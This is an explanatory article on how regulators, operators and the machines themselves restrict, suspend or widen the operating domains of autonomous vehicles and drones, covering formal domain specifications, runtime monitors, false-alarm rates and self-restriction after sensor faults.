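# Restricting, suspending and widening the operating permissions of autonomous AI systems

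## Operating permissions and who can change them

An operating permission is a permit, approval or certificate that lets an autonomous system work under stated conditions. A robotaxi company might hold one for a single city, and a drone company might hold one for rural flights in daylight. The certifying body grants the permission and can change it. The certifying body is usually a government regulator, though some governments authorise an outside organisation instead. The operator holds the permission and runs the machines. In California, the permit goes to the maker of the driving technology, which at a robotaxi company such as Waymo is also the operator.

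A person's driving licence carries few conditions because most people can generally cope with unfamiliar roads and weather. Machines are less consistent. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) attributes this largely to equipment, because what an automated vehicle can do depends on the quality of its sensors and the response of actuators such as the brakes, and its surroundings affect how well it performs. If a regulator allowed such a vehicle everywhere, that would include places where nobody had shown that it works.

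California's permit for driverless cars that have moved beyond testing shows what these conditions can look like. Under the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the permit sets the road types, geographic area, maximum speed, days and hours of operation, and vehicle models. It also lists circumstances, such as bad weather, in which the cars cannot operate reliably. The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026).

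### Designed for, permitted in, and in now

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driving. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers designed it to function in. The usual reference for the term is *J3016* (2021), the vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. The definition covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. *J3016* gives the example of a vehicle that works only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another example is a truck that collects parts from a sea port and drives them along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

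The maker sets the operational design domain (ODD). In its best-practice guidance, AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, calls the ODD "part and parcel of a product's overall design". It says that both the technology and the business model shape the ODD, and that outsiders are mostly not suited to specifying it. An outside body can, however, decide how much of the ODD the operator may use. The permitted domain is the part of the ODD in which the certifying body currently allows operation.

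The conditions around a vehicle at a given moment are separate from both its operational design domain (ODD), which is what it was designed to handle, and its permit, which is what the certifying body allows. Suppose engineers designed a robotaxi for freeways and city streets, by day and by night, in clear weather and in rain, but not in thick fog. The certifying body has so far allowed it on city streets only. If thick fog rolls in while the car is carrying a passenger down a city street, the car is still within its permit but outside its ODD, and it has to respond within seconds. On a clear afternoon, the same car could drive on the freeway as its engineers intended, but that would break the terms of its permit. The operator, rather than the car, has to resolve that restriction by persuading the certifying body that the car is safe on freeways.

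The permitted domain *P* is a subset of the ODD *D*, and the car should drive normally only while the present conditions *x* belong to *P*. Shakeri places both sets inside a larger one, the operational domain, which covers all the physical surroundings, weather and traffic that vehicles can meet. Shakeri criticizes the SAE definition of the ODD because it leaves "operating condition" undefined and doesn't relate the ODD to the operational domain, so different engineering teams can read the same ODD differently.

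The boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) is also less clear in practice than in the notation. SAE International accepts that some conditions change quickly during a trip and that a brief change need not count as leaving the ODD. In its example, a system that requires visible lane lines loses them for a short stretch and keeps driving by using other means to steer, such as a digital map or the car ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, the system hands over to the human. The automated driving system itself determines when a change is large enough to count as leaving the ODD, which is convenient but also a weakness.

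Legal texts do not always distinguish between the conditions a system was designed for and those in which it is permitted to operate. For example, the California DMV lists "reduction in operational design domain" among the restrictions it can impose. Such an order reduces the domain in which the car is permitted to operate, but the domain it was designed for stays the same.

### The safety case and how it ages

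A certifying body needs a safety case as well as test results to decide how much of the ODD to permit. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for building one. It splits the top of the argument into two claims, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains so outside it. The second claim, which is the relevant one for the robotaxi in fog, is necessary because vehicles do leave that context, sometimes as planned, when a human takes over, and sometimes by accident.

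The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* has a similar definition, under which the argument must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Applicants must describe their evidence on malfunctions, the limits of a system that is working as intended, the AI components, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. How safe is safe enough remains a separate dispute, and Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already given an acceptable answer.

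A safety case covers one use in one environment, so it weakens when either changes, and for a robotaxi both keep changing. The operator releases new software, road crews close lanes, cities repaint junctions, legislatures amend traffic codes, and the weather can turn within the hour. The California DMV makes companies certify that they will update the driving system when safety or a change in the law requires it, and that they will keep revising their maps as the roads change. The car on the road a year after approval may therefore differ a good deal from the one the regulator assessed.

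Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, conclude that approval based on a single assessment suits autonomous AI systems badly. They propose dynamic certification, in which the certifying body repeatedly revises the permitted uses. Their case relies on machines that learn and adapt as they operate, but it does not need that premise, because even a vehicle that learns nothing on the road gets new software and encounters new roadworks.

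If this argument is right, some existing arrangements look too static. The method of Hawkins and colleagues covers only work done before deployment and leaves safety management during operation to others. A California deployment permit has no expiry date and lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company surrenders it. The company must get approval before it adds a road type, a new area or a new vehicle model, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or makes a few other listed changes. A new software version is not on the list, so the permit can stay in force through many versions, provided none takes the car beyond the approved limits. Because the permit never comes up for renewal, any reassessment depends largely on the regulator's power to change it while it is in force.

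### Five kinds of change

| Change | Effect on the permission | Example for the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removes part of the permitted domain or adds a condition; the rest stands | No driving after dark, or a test driver on board |
| Suspension | Halts all or part of the permission temporarily, until the operator corrects stated problems | No driverless service until the company repairs a braking fault |
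| Revocation | Cancels the permission | The company loses its permit |
| Restoration | Gives back what an earlier restriction or suspension took away | Night driving resumes |
| Widening | Adds conditions that the permission did not cover before | Freeways join the city streets |

Most of these words have counterparts in conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. The international vocabulary for it is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, in which a certificate is a "statement of conformity". NIST, the US standards agency, reprints the entry on suspension in *Suspension*. The entry defines it as a temporary restriction of the statement, by the body that issued it, for all or part of its scope. The body may suspend the statement because the product no longer meets the requirements, but the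 certificate's holder can also ask for a suspension.

These terms fit autonomous vehicles well enough, though "restriction" and "partial suspension" overlap. If a regulator bars a robotaxi from freeways until the company fixes a fault, that is a restriction in the Californian sense and would also count as a partial suspension under ISO/IEC 17000. "Restriction" is still a useful separate term because a restriction need not be temporary or reduce the area where the vehicles may drive. For example, the California DMV can leave that area unchanged but require a test driver in the car or reduce the number of vehicles.

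The international vocabulary prefers the term "withdrawal" for cancellation. NIST's *Withdrawal* explains the term as revocation or cancellation of the statement. The 2004 edition of the vocabulary had a term for taking away a certificate, but there was no term for restoring one until the 2020 edition.

Restoring a permission and widening one can both let the same car drive on more roads, but they require different evidence. To have a restriction lifted in California, a company must show that it has fixed the deficiencies that led to it. It submits data on how it did so, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied. To widen its permit, the company must show that the car can handle something it has never had permission to do, so it files an amended application with an updated safety case and further test miles.

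### The machine, the operator and the certifying body

Three parties can restrict what an autonomous vehicle does, and the automated driving system is the fastest of them. It can respond within seconds when a component fails or the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to drive in. Under SAE International's levels of automation, a Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after alerting that person. A Level 4 system, the kind used in driverless taxis, has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

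A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The appropriate state depends on the situation, and BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might halt at once. SAE International also counts a stop in the current lane. "Minimal" is relative, since other drivers still have to avoid a car stopped in a live lane.

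The machine has the best information about its immediate surroundings and its own faults. A Level 4 system monitors the vehicle and its own driving, and may slow down or move to a safer place before it stops. It doesn't have information about what has happened to other cars unless the operator passes that on. It can also fail to notice its own errors. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it may not detect that conditions have changed, and then no fallback begins.

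The operator usually acts over hours or days. Its staff check that vehicles are fit for service, dispatch them and choose their routes, so they can keep cars off a particular road or hold them in the depot when the forecast is bad. Remote assistants can give a stuck vehicle a new path around unannounced roadworks. Instructions can be sent quickly, and the California DMV requires companies to direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message. Most of the hours presumably go on finding out what went wrong and deciding how to respond. An operator may also go further than a regulator's order requires. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway driving across the United States in November 2026 after California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

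The operator's engineers have records from the whole fleet, so they can spot patterns that no single car could detect, and they know which software version each car was running. They generally lack equivalent records from competitors. They can also miss an event for the same reason the cars failed to flag it. The operator loses revenue whenever it stops the service, so outsiders have a reason not to leave that decision entirely to it.

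A certifying body typically takes days to months to change a system's operating permissions. In California, the DMV must ordinarily give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit for autonomous vehicles. It can act immediately in certain cases, including an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. Even then, officials can't act until they learn that something has happened.

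The DMV learns of faults mostly at second hand. Companies report their mileage, system failures and any immobilised driverless vehicles every quarter, so a fault that appears in early January may not show up in the routine figures until 31 March. Other channels are faster. A company that receives a police notice of an alleged traffic violation must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has asked for priority review. The DMV can also demand video, software version numbers and an account of every similar incident, but it has to know what to ask for, and the company compiles the answer. Unlike any single operator, the DMV has a view across companies, along with complaints from police, local agencies and the public.

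The robotaxi should drive only in conditions that the certifying body permits, the operator currently serves, and the car can handle in its present state. Any of the three can narrow these conditions without the consent of the others. The car can resume its trip when the fog lifts, and the operator can reopen a street that it closed on its own initiative, but the permitted domain can be widened only if the certifying body agrees.

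## Writing the operating domain as conditions and checking them during operation

A human dispatcher can apply a permit that rules out "bad weather", but a vehicle's computer can't check it until somebody decides which measurements count as bad weather and where the limit lies. This precision also lets everyone see exactly which conditions were removed and which remain when the certifying body changes a permission.

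### A common list of attributes

An attribute is one property of a vehicle's surroundings, such as the type of road or the rate of rainfall. Engineers pick attributes from a taxonomy, which sorts them into classes and subclasses. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a taxonomy for automated road vehicles with three top-level classes. Scenery covers things that stay in place, including lanes, road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures on the road. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, lighting and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

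ISO drew on an earlier British list, PAS 1883, from 2020. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) turned that list into guidance on applying the ISO standard, with more examples and a fuller account of the grammar. ASAM, a standards association, provides a file format, OpenODD, that companies can use to share an operational design domain (ODD) as structured text or a spreadsheet.

The same attributes can describe the ODD, the permitted domain and the vehicle's present surroundings, which ISO calls the "current operational domain". Software can therefore compare these descriptions line by line, provided the boundaries are objective. "Light rain", for example, needs a numerical definition. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues) quotes a rule from an earlier domain language that counts rain as light when the droplet size and the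 rain rate are both below set values. ISO 34503 covers how to write such boundaries down, but not the requirements for monitoring them.

### A domain as a set of allowed combinations

Shakeri builds a domain out of short statements, each consisting of an attribute, a comparison sign and a value, such as "road type = motorway". Several statements joined by "and" make a specification. The domain is the set of all combinations of attribute values that make the specification true. A computer checks whether a vehicle is inside its domain by putting the current value of each attribute into the specification and working out whether it is true.

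Here is a small permit for a robotaxi, in which ∈ means "is one of" and ∧ means "and":

*P*₀ = (road ∈ {residential, arterial, freeway}) ∧ (weather ∈ {dry, rain, light fog}) ∧ (light ∈ {day, night}) ∧ (speed ≤ 65 mph)

Leaving speed aside, the permit allows 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Suppose the certifying body now wants to take away freeways and light fog. It can leave the original text alone and add two conditions:

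*P*₁ = *P*₀ ∧ (road ≠ freeway) ∧ (weather ≠ light fog)

Removing freeways leaves 12 combinations, and removing light fog as well leaves 8. An extra condition joined by "and" can remove combinations but never add any, so an order in this form can only narrow the permission. Such an order is also easy to undo in part. Once the operator has fixed the problem with fog, the certifying body can delete the fog condition and keep the freeway ban. Widening the permission to include snow, however, would require the certifying body to add snow to the weather list inside *P*₀.

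Both sides also need to agree on how to treat conditions the permit doesn't mention. The robotaxi's permit has no line about smoke. Shakeri describes a "permissive assumption", under which a system may operate at any value of an attribute that the specification leaves out, so the robotaxi could drive through wildfire smoke. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, take the opposite approach and include only what the specification explicitly lists. The difference matters most when somebody edits the permit. If a clerk deleted the weather line, a permissive reading would let the car drive in a blizzard, whereas a restrictive reading would leave it with no permitted weather. A restrictive reading seems the safer default for a certifying body, though it requires longer documents.

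Skoglund and colleagues write the domain in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple that can reject invalid entries automatically. In their example, a lane width must fall between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and whoever writes the domain must choose left-hand or right-hand traffic because the template has no default. They also want version control to record each change with its rationale and approval. Such a record for an operating permission would show which conditions applied on the day of a crash.

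### Rain, darkness, and rain in darkness

A robotaxi may be safe enough in the rain by day and on dry roads after dark, but not on a rainy night, when its cameras have little light to work with and headlights glare off the wet road. Tests of rain and of darkness separately would not reveal this. The certifying body can exclude the combination with one more condition, in which ¬ means "not":

*P*₂ = *P*₁ ∧ ¬(weather = rain ∧ light = night)

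This removes rainy nights on residential and arterial roads and leaves 6 of the 8 combinations. A list of permitted values for each attribute could not express this restriction, because striking out "rain" would also ban rainy afternoons, and striking out "night" would also ban dry nights. Separate limits on numerical attributes produce a box, but the region in which a machine is safe may be a box with a corner missing.

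*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the range of each parameter from the relations between parameters, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. It points out that one otherwise detailed framework cannot handle limits on combinations of parameters. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, allows for such limits by defining the ODD so that the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another.

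It is hard to know which combinations of conditions to exclude. Twenty attributes with three values each give about 3.5 billion combinations, far more than anyone can test, and experts won't think of every bad pairing. Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition that belongs in the domain becomes an anchor point, and a new condition scores between 0 and 1 according to how close it lies to the anchors. It counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. If a known bad condition scores too high, the software reduces the influence of the nearby anchors until the score is low enough. This method can follow an irregular boundary that no expert would have drawn by hand. However, a score computed from thousands of data points is much harder for a regulator to read, debate or write into an order than "no rain at night".

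Software can check the logic of hand-written conditions before anyone relies on it. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, translate a domain from YAML, a plain text format, into formulas for a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true. Their example is a parking assistant that needs a parking area more than 12 metres long on a curve. It must not operate where the surface has puddles or snow and the space lies on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. They then describe a 13-metre space on the snowy shoulder of a curve. The solver finds that the formulas cannot all be true, so this situation is outside the domain, although neither the snow nor the shoulder would have excluded it alone.

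The tool can also check the domain's conditions without testing a particular situation. If the solver finds no solution, the conditions contradict one another and the machine can never operate. This could easily happen to a permit after several amendments by different officials. A certifying body could also use the same kind of solver to search for situations that the new permit allows and the old one did not. If there are any, an amendment meant as a restriction has widened the permission somewhere.

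### A runtime monitor, step by step

A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether stated conditions still hold. Suppose the robotaxi has permission *P*₂ and is carrying a passenger along an arterial road in the rain, late in the afternoon.

1. The sensors deliver raw input, including camera images, a satellite position fix and readings from a rain sensor and a light sensor.
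2. Software turns the input into an estimate of each attribute. The position and a map give "arterial". The rain rate is above the threshold for "rain", and the light level is still above the threshold for "day".
3. The monitor puts these estimates into *P*₂. The result is true until dusk, when the light estimate changes to "night" and completes the forbidden pair.
4. The monitor issues a verdict, which is now "outside". It needs a third verdict, "unknown", for times when a sensor has failed or two sensors disagree. Counting "unknown" as "inside" would defeat the purpose.
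5. The automated driving system responds. It might turn off at the next safe place and stop there, while the operator sends no new passengers to that car until the rain clears.

Most of the risk lies in step 2, and the logic in step 3 is easier. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through a safety argument for automated trucks that leave their ODD. The developer has to show separately that the truck classifies each condition correctly, that it recognises when it leaves the domain, and that recognising an exit leads to a safe manoeuvre. The paper suggests tracking how often the truck fails to detect snowfall. If that rate rises above its threshold, the safety argument no longer holds, even if the rest of the monitor is sound.

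When a condition hovers around a limit, a vehicle can repeatedly leave and re-enter its operating domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose domain ends when a delay exceeds 250 milliseconds. A common remedy is to set two thresholds. For example, a car that leaves its domain at 4 mm of rain an hour does not return until the rate drops below 3 mm. An early warning before the limit also gives the vehicle time to find a good place to stop. An undetected exit is worse than repeated crossings because, if something then goes wrong, it may be a matter of luck whether the vehicle can still stop safely.

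### The German Aerospace Center's flight tests

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built and flew a monitor of this kind. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) concerns air taxis, which will need to detect people on the landing pad. A machine-learning component searches images from the onboard camera for people, and the aircraft has to abort the landing if the component finds one. A false detection would usually just make the aircraft abort a safe landing, but missing a person could be fatal.

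The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The team wrote one domain for the aircraft and a narrower one for the person detector. The aircraft's domain allowed altitudes up to 100 metres and speeds up to 15 metres per second. The detector's domain covered altitudes from 20 to 50 metres and speeds up to 10 metres per second, with the camera tilted no more than 10 degrees and the drone inside set boundaries on the airfield. The team capped altitude for the detector because a person seen from higher up covers too few pixels, and capped speed because flying faster can blur the picture. It based the exact values on the training data and engineering judgment.

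One monitor compared altitude, speed, camera angle and position with the limits. The satellite receiver did not measure height above the ground, so the software had to take the terrain height from a map and subtract it from the receiver's altitude reading. A second monitor measured the images' brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and quantity of edges, and compared the results with the training images. A software switch treated the detector's output as trustworthy only when neither monitor had found a problem.

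The team made twelve flights, several deliberately outside the detector's domain, for instance at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all the labelled images, 74% of the detector's detections were real mannequins (a precision of 0.74), and it found 51% of the mannequins in view (a recall of 0.51). On the labelled images from inside the domain, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

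On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a monitor that relied on them would not have detected the blur. The edge measure did separate the flights, staying at or below 0.01 with the tape on and at or above 0.1 on the flights inside the domain.

These results are good evidence that the team set sensible limits. They are weaker evidence of how much safety a monitor would add in service, because the size of the improvement depends on how many bad flights the team chose to include. Even inside the domain, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight, and checks on altitude or speed will not catch such misses. The monitor was also not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether an aircraft would respond correctly to a warning.

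Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe how to produce such a monitor from a written domain. They use RTLola, a language for checking streams of readings that arrive over time. An RTLola specification names the incoming streams and lists triggers, the conditions that should raise an alarm. Their domain file limits the drone's altitude to between 20 and 50 metres, with warnings at 25 and 45. A program converts these limits and warnings into triggers that fire when the altitude reading drops below 200 or exceeds 230, with warnings at 205 and 225. The trigger values are 180 higher because the drone's log recorded altitude above sea level.

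That offset shows where mistakes can happen. The log also recorded altitude in millimetres, and an engineer had to match each name in the domain file to a name in the log by hand. An engineer who forgot the conversion could produce a monitor that ran without reporting an error but checked the wrong height. The team tested the method on logs from real drone flights and on simulated airliner flights that they had deliberately taken outside the permitted limits. The automatic conversion is useful for adjustable permissions because engineers can change a limit by editing the domain file and regenerating the monitor, rather than rewriting the monitoring code.

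### Detecting unfamiliar input

Written conditions cover only the attributes someone thought to include. A machine-learning model can also fail on input that meets all of them, because its training data contained nothing similar. Engineers call such input "out-of-distribution". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the model as an approximation of the ODD that covers some parts poorly. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign missing from the training images is inside the ODD but still out-of-distribution.

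A detector of unfamiliar input scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. DLR's image monitor is a simple example. Other detectors check the system's outputs. A self-driving car constantly predicts where nearby road users will go, and moments later it can compare those predictions with where they went. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method for detecting when the prediction errors shift to a different pattern. One bad prediction could be chance, so the detector has to accumulate evidence. Waiting longer produces fewer false alarms but leaves the car driving for longer in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers therefore report both the delay before detection and the average time between false alarms.

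Choosing a threshold involves a similar compromise. Many research papers summarise a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, a deployed detector uses only one. A more practical measure is the share of normal cases the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal cases. A detector that could not tell normal cases from abnormal ones would flag about 95% of the normal cases too.

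*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several kinds of monitor work together. The monitored model finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the approved approach. An unfamiliar-input monitor checked the same four image properties as DLR's monitor. A model-behaviour monitor looked inside the neural network for patterns unlike those that accompany correct detections. The model made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's figures.

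| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of the model's errors caught | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar input | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Model behaviour | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% |

The monitors complemented one another, since each caught errors that the others missed. Together they rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, but rejecting 41% of the images at random would be expected to catch 41% of the errors. Only the model-behaviour monitor clearly beat chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, whose job is to reject images from outside the approved approach whether or not the model can handle them. Even so, the monitors discarded 39% of the good runway detections, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability this low rules out use in safety-critical systems.

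They also added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images. In light fog, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught 37% of the model's errors. In the heaviest fog it caught 96%, but it also rejected 94% of the images the model got right, so it barely distinguished errors from correct answers. Rejecting nearly everything in heavy fog may be acceptable if the permit excludes fog anyway. Frosted-glass blur was harder to detect, and at medium strength the monitor caught fewer than one in six errors.

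### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a robotaxi spends 1 minute in 1,000 outside its operating domain, and its detector flags 95% of those minutes but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 91% of the flagged minutes will be false alarms.

Over 100,000 minutes of driving, the car is outside its domain for 100 minutes, and the detector flags 95 of them. It is inside for the other 99,900, and the detector flags 999 of those. That makes 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 9%. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

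P(outside | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

The car would have a false alarm about every 100 minutes. If it pulled over each time, passengers would soon stop using the service, and the unnecessary stops would create hazards for other traffic. For even half of the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% without missing any more exits from the operating domain.

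The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often the car is outside its domain. On a stormy evening, the same car might spend 1 minute in 10 outside its domain, and about 91% of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. An operator can therefore require less evidence for stopping the car when the forecast is bad and more on a clear day.

Another option is to act only when two detectors agree. If both have the rates above and their errors are independent, they flag about 90 of the 100 bad minutes together and only 10 of the 99,900 good ones, so 90% of the joint alarms are real. However, the car now misses 10 bad minutes instead of 5. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two detectors that read the same camera will often make the same mistake at the same moment, and a pair that always erred together would be no better than one.

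Engineers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single weak alarm might make the car slow down and leave more room, and only a persistent one would make it stop. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but not less frequent. It does not work for every condition, because a car on a road its permit excludes is still violating the permit after it slows down.

### What a monitor cannot detect

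A vehicle can't enforce a condition on board that it can't sense. Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that without a suitable sensor, nobody can determine whether the machine is inside its ODD, so the machine-learning component cannot be used safely. A sensor that fails in flight has the same effect. Some conditions are easy to write but hard to measure. For example, a domain might exclude cobblestones, but few sensors can reliably tell them from concrete.

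The runway experiment had such a gap. Dario and colleagues defined the domain as clear daylight without fog or rain, but their images came with no weather data, so the domain monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angle. When they added fog, the monitor could not detect that the domain's conditions no longer held. A certifying body that reads only the written conditions could easily miss this. It would do better to ask which sensor measures each condition and how often the measurement is wrong.

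Sometimes the information can come from elsewhere, such as a weather service that warns the operator of a coming storm, though it is less help with a sudden patch of fog. Software can also infer conditions it cannot measure. Torfah's *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* trains monitors to predict from observable data whether a system is about to leave its domain. Because these monitors rely on machine learning, they will miss some exits and raise some false alarms.

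A monitor can also fail in the same way as the system it checks. If a car's permit bars roadworks and the monitor gets its list of objects from the car's camera software, a row of cones missed by that software will be missing from the monitor's list too. The monitor will then still report that the car is within its permitted conditions. This makes construction zones, where robotaxis have had incidents, a hard case.

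In the runway experiment, the model made errors on 82% of the images with the heaviest noise. The model-behaviour monitor, which depends on the network's internal signals, caught only 6% of those errors, compared with 20% of errors on ordinary images. The simpler unfamiliar-input monitor, which measured the images directly, caught all the errors on the noisy images, but only by rejecting every image.

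A monitor needs at least one source of information that the driving software does not control. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) compares the lane markings and landmarks that the vehicle detects with those on a detailed map. A mismatch suggests a problem with the vehicle's perception or with the place. Near roadworks the map itself may be out of date, so a mismatch could mean either that the car has misread the lane or that a road crew has moved it, and slowing down is sensible in both cases.

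## How a machine narrows its own domain when its abilities degrade

A permit's limits are based on a vehicle in working order. Suppose engineers set a robotaxi's top speed at 65 mph because its lidar can detect obstacles 150 metres ahead. If mud then covers part of the lidar, 65 mph is too fast, but a runtime monitor that checks only the road and the weather will not detect the problem, because neither has changed.

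*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that even if a monitor detects the mud, it cannot decide what to do about it. Stopping at once can be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a simulation in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers judged this response unsafe under the simulation's assumptions about braking and reaction times. After a minor fault it may be safer to drive slowly to a car park, provided the car can work out which roads and speeds it can still handle.

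### From a fault to a smaller domain

Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, proposed that a vehicle should work out, while driving, which part of its operational design domain (ODD) it can still handle safely with its present faults. This part is its restricted operational domain, which it determines in five steps.

1. Health monitors detect a fault, such as a lidar that returns far fewer points than usual.
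2. The software works out which abilities remain. The car may still detect obstacles, but only up to 60 metres away.
3. A component called the ROD manager removes the conditions that need the lost ability, which leaves the restricted operational domain.
4. The ROD monitor compares this domain with the present conditions.
5. A supervisor selects the response. The car can continue if it is inside the restricted domain and its route stays there. It needs a new route if the road ahead leads out of the domain, and it has to slow down or stop if it is already outside.

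Colwell built a proof of concept at the University of Waterloo, which has its own automated research vehicle, and calls the outcome promising in the thesis *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. A proof of concept can show that the parts work together, but showing that the car usually computes the right domain would take tests with many kinds of fault. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) add in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* that Colwell's team left the integration of monitoring results into the driving software for future work. Without that link, the supervisor can order an emergency manoeuvre, but the route planner may keep choosing freeways.

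The hardest step is working out how a fault affects what the car can do. A monitor that reports only whether the radar works doesn't show how well the car can still follow other traffic. Nolte and colleagues therefore favour a graph that links each ability to the others it depends on and gives each one a quality score. Keeping a safe distance, for example, depends on braking, detecting the vehicle ahead and estimating its speed. If the score for one ability falls, the software can follow the graph upwards to find the effect on the abilities that depend on it.

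*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) gives a formula for combining the scores of overlapping sensors. If a camera provides 0.8 of an ability and a lidar provides 0.7, together they provide 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.7) = 0.94. Losing the lidar lowers the score to 0.8. The vehicle's overall score is the lowest score among its required layers, such as sensing, computing and braking. Ferreira and Fallahi treat the formula as a rule of thumb rather than a probability, and it needs a separate correction for causes such as fog, which can degrade both sensors at once.

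A good overall score can also hide a gap in one direction. A car that loses the radar at its left rear corner may still detect nearly everything around it but miss a motorcycle coming up fast in the next lane. Ferreira and Fallahi therefore check each region around the vehicle separately. The abilities the car needs also depend on its plan, since finishing the trip takes more of them than pulling over. They tested the method on an invented vehicle with invented parameters, so their results illustrate the calculation but provide little evidence about any real car.

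### Stopping within the sensing range

A car should be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. If *v* is its speed, *a* its braking deceleration, *t* its reaction time and *d* its sensing range, then:

*v*²/(2*a*) + *vt* ≤ *d*

The first term is the braking distance, and the second is the distance the car covers before the brakes act. Solving for the highest safe speed gives:

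*v*ₘₐₓ = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*)

The table uses a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a dry road and 2.5 m/s² on a wet one. It assumes that a car needs to drive at least 80 km/h to keep up with traffic on a freeway and at least 50 km/h on an arterial road.

| Sensing range | Top speed, dry | Top speed, wet | Roads that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 111 km/h | 90 km/h | Freeway, arterial, residential |
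| 60 m | 66 km/h | 54 km/h | Arterial, residential |
| 30 m | 43 km/h | 36 km/h | Residential |

When dirt on the lidar cuts its range to 60 metres, the fault adds the condition "speed ≤ 66 km/h". Driving on the freeway requires "speed ≥ 80 km/h". No speed satisfies both, so the car's domain no longer includes the freeway, even though nobody wrote a rule about freeways and dirty lidars. Halving the range again, to 30 metres, lowers the top speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

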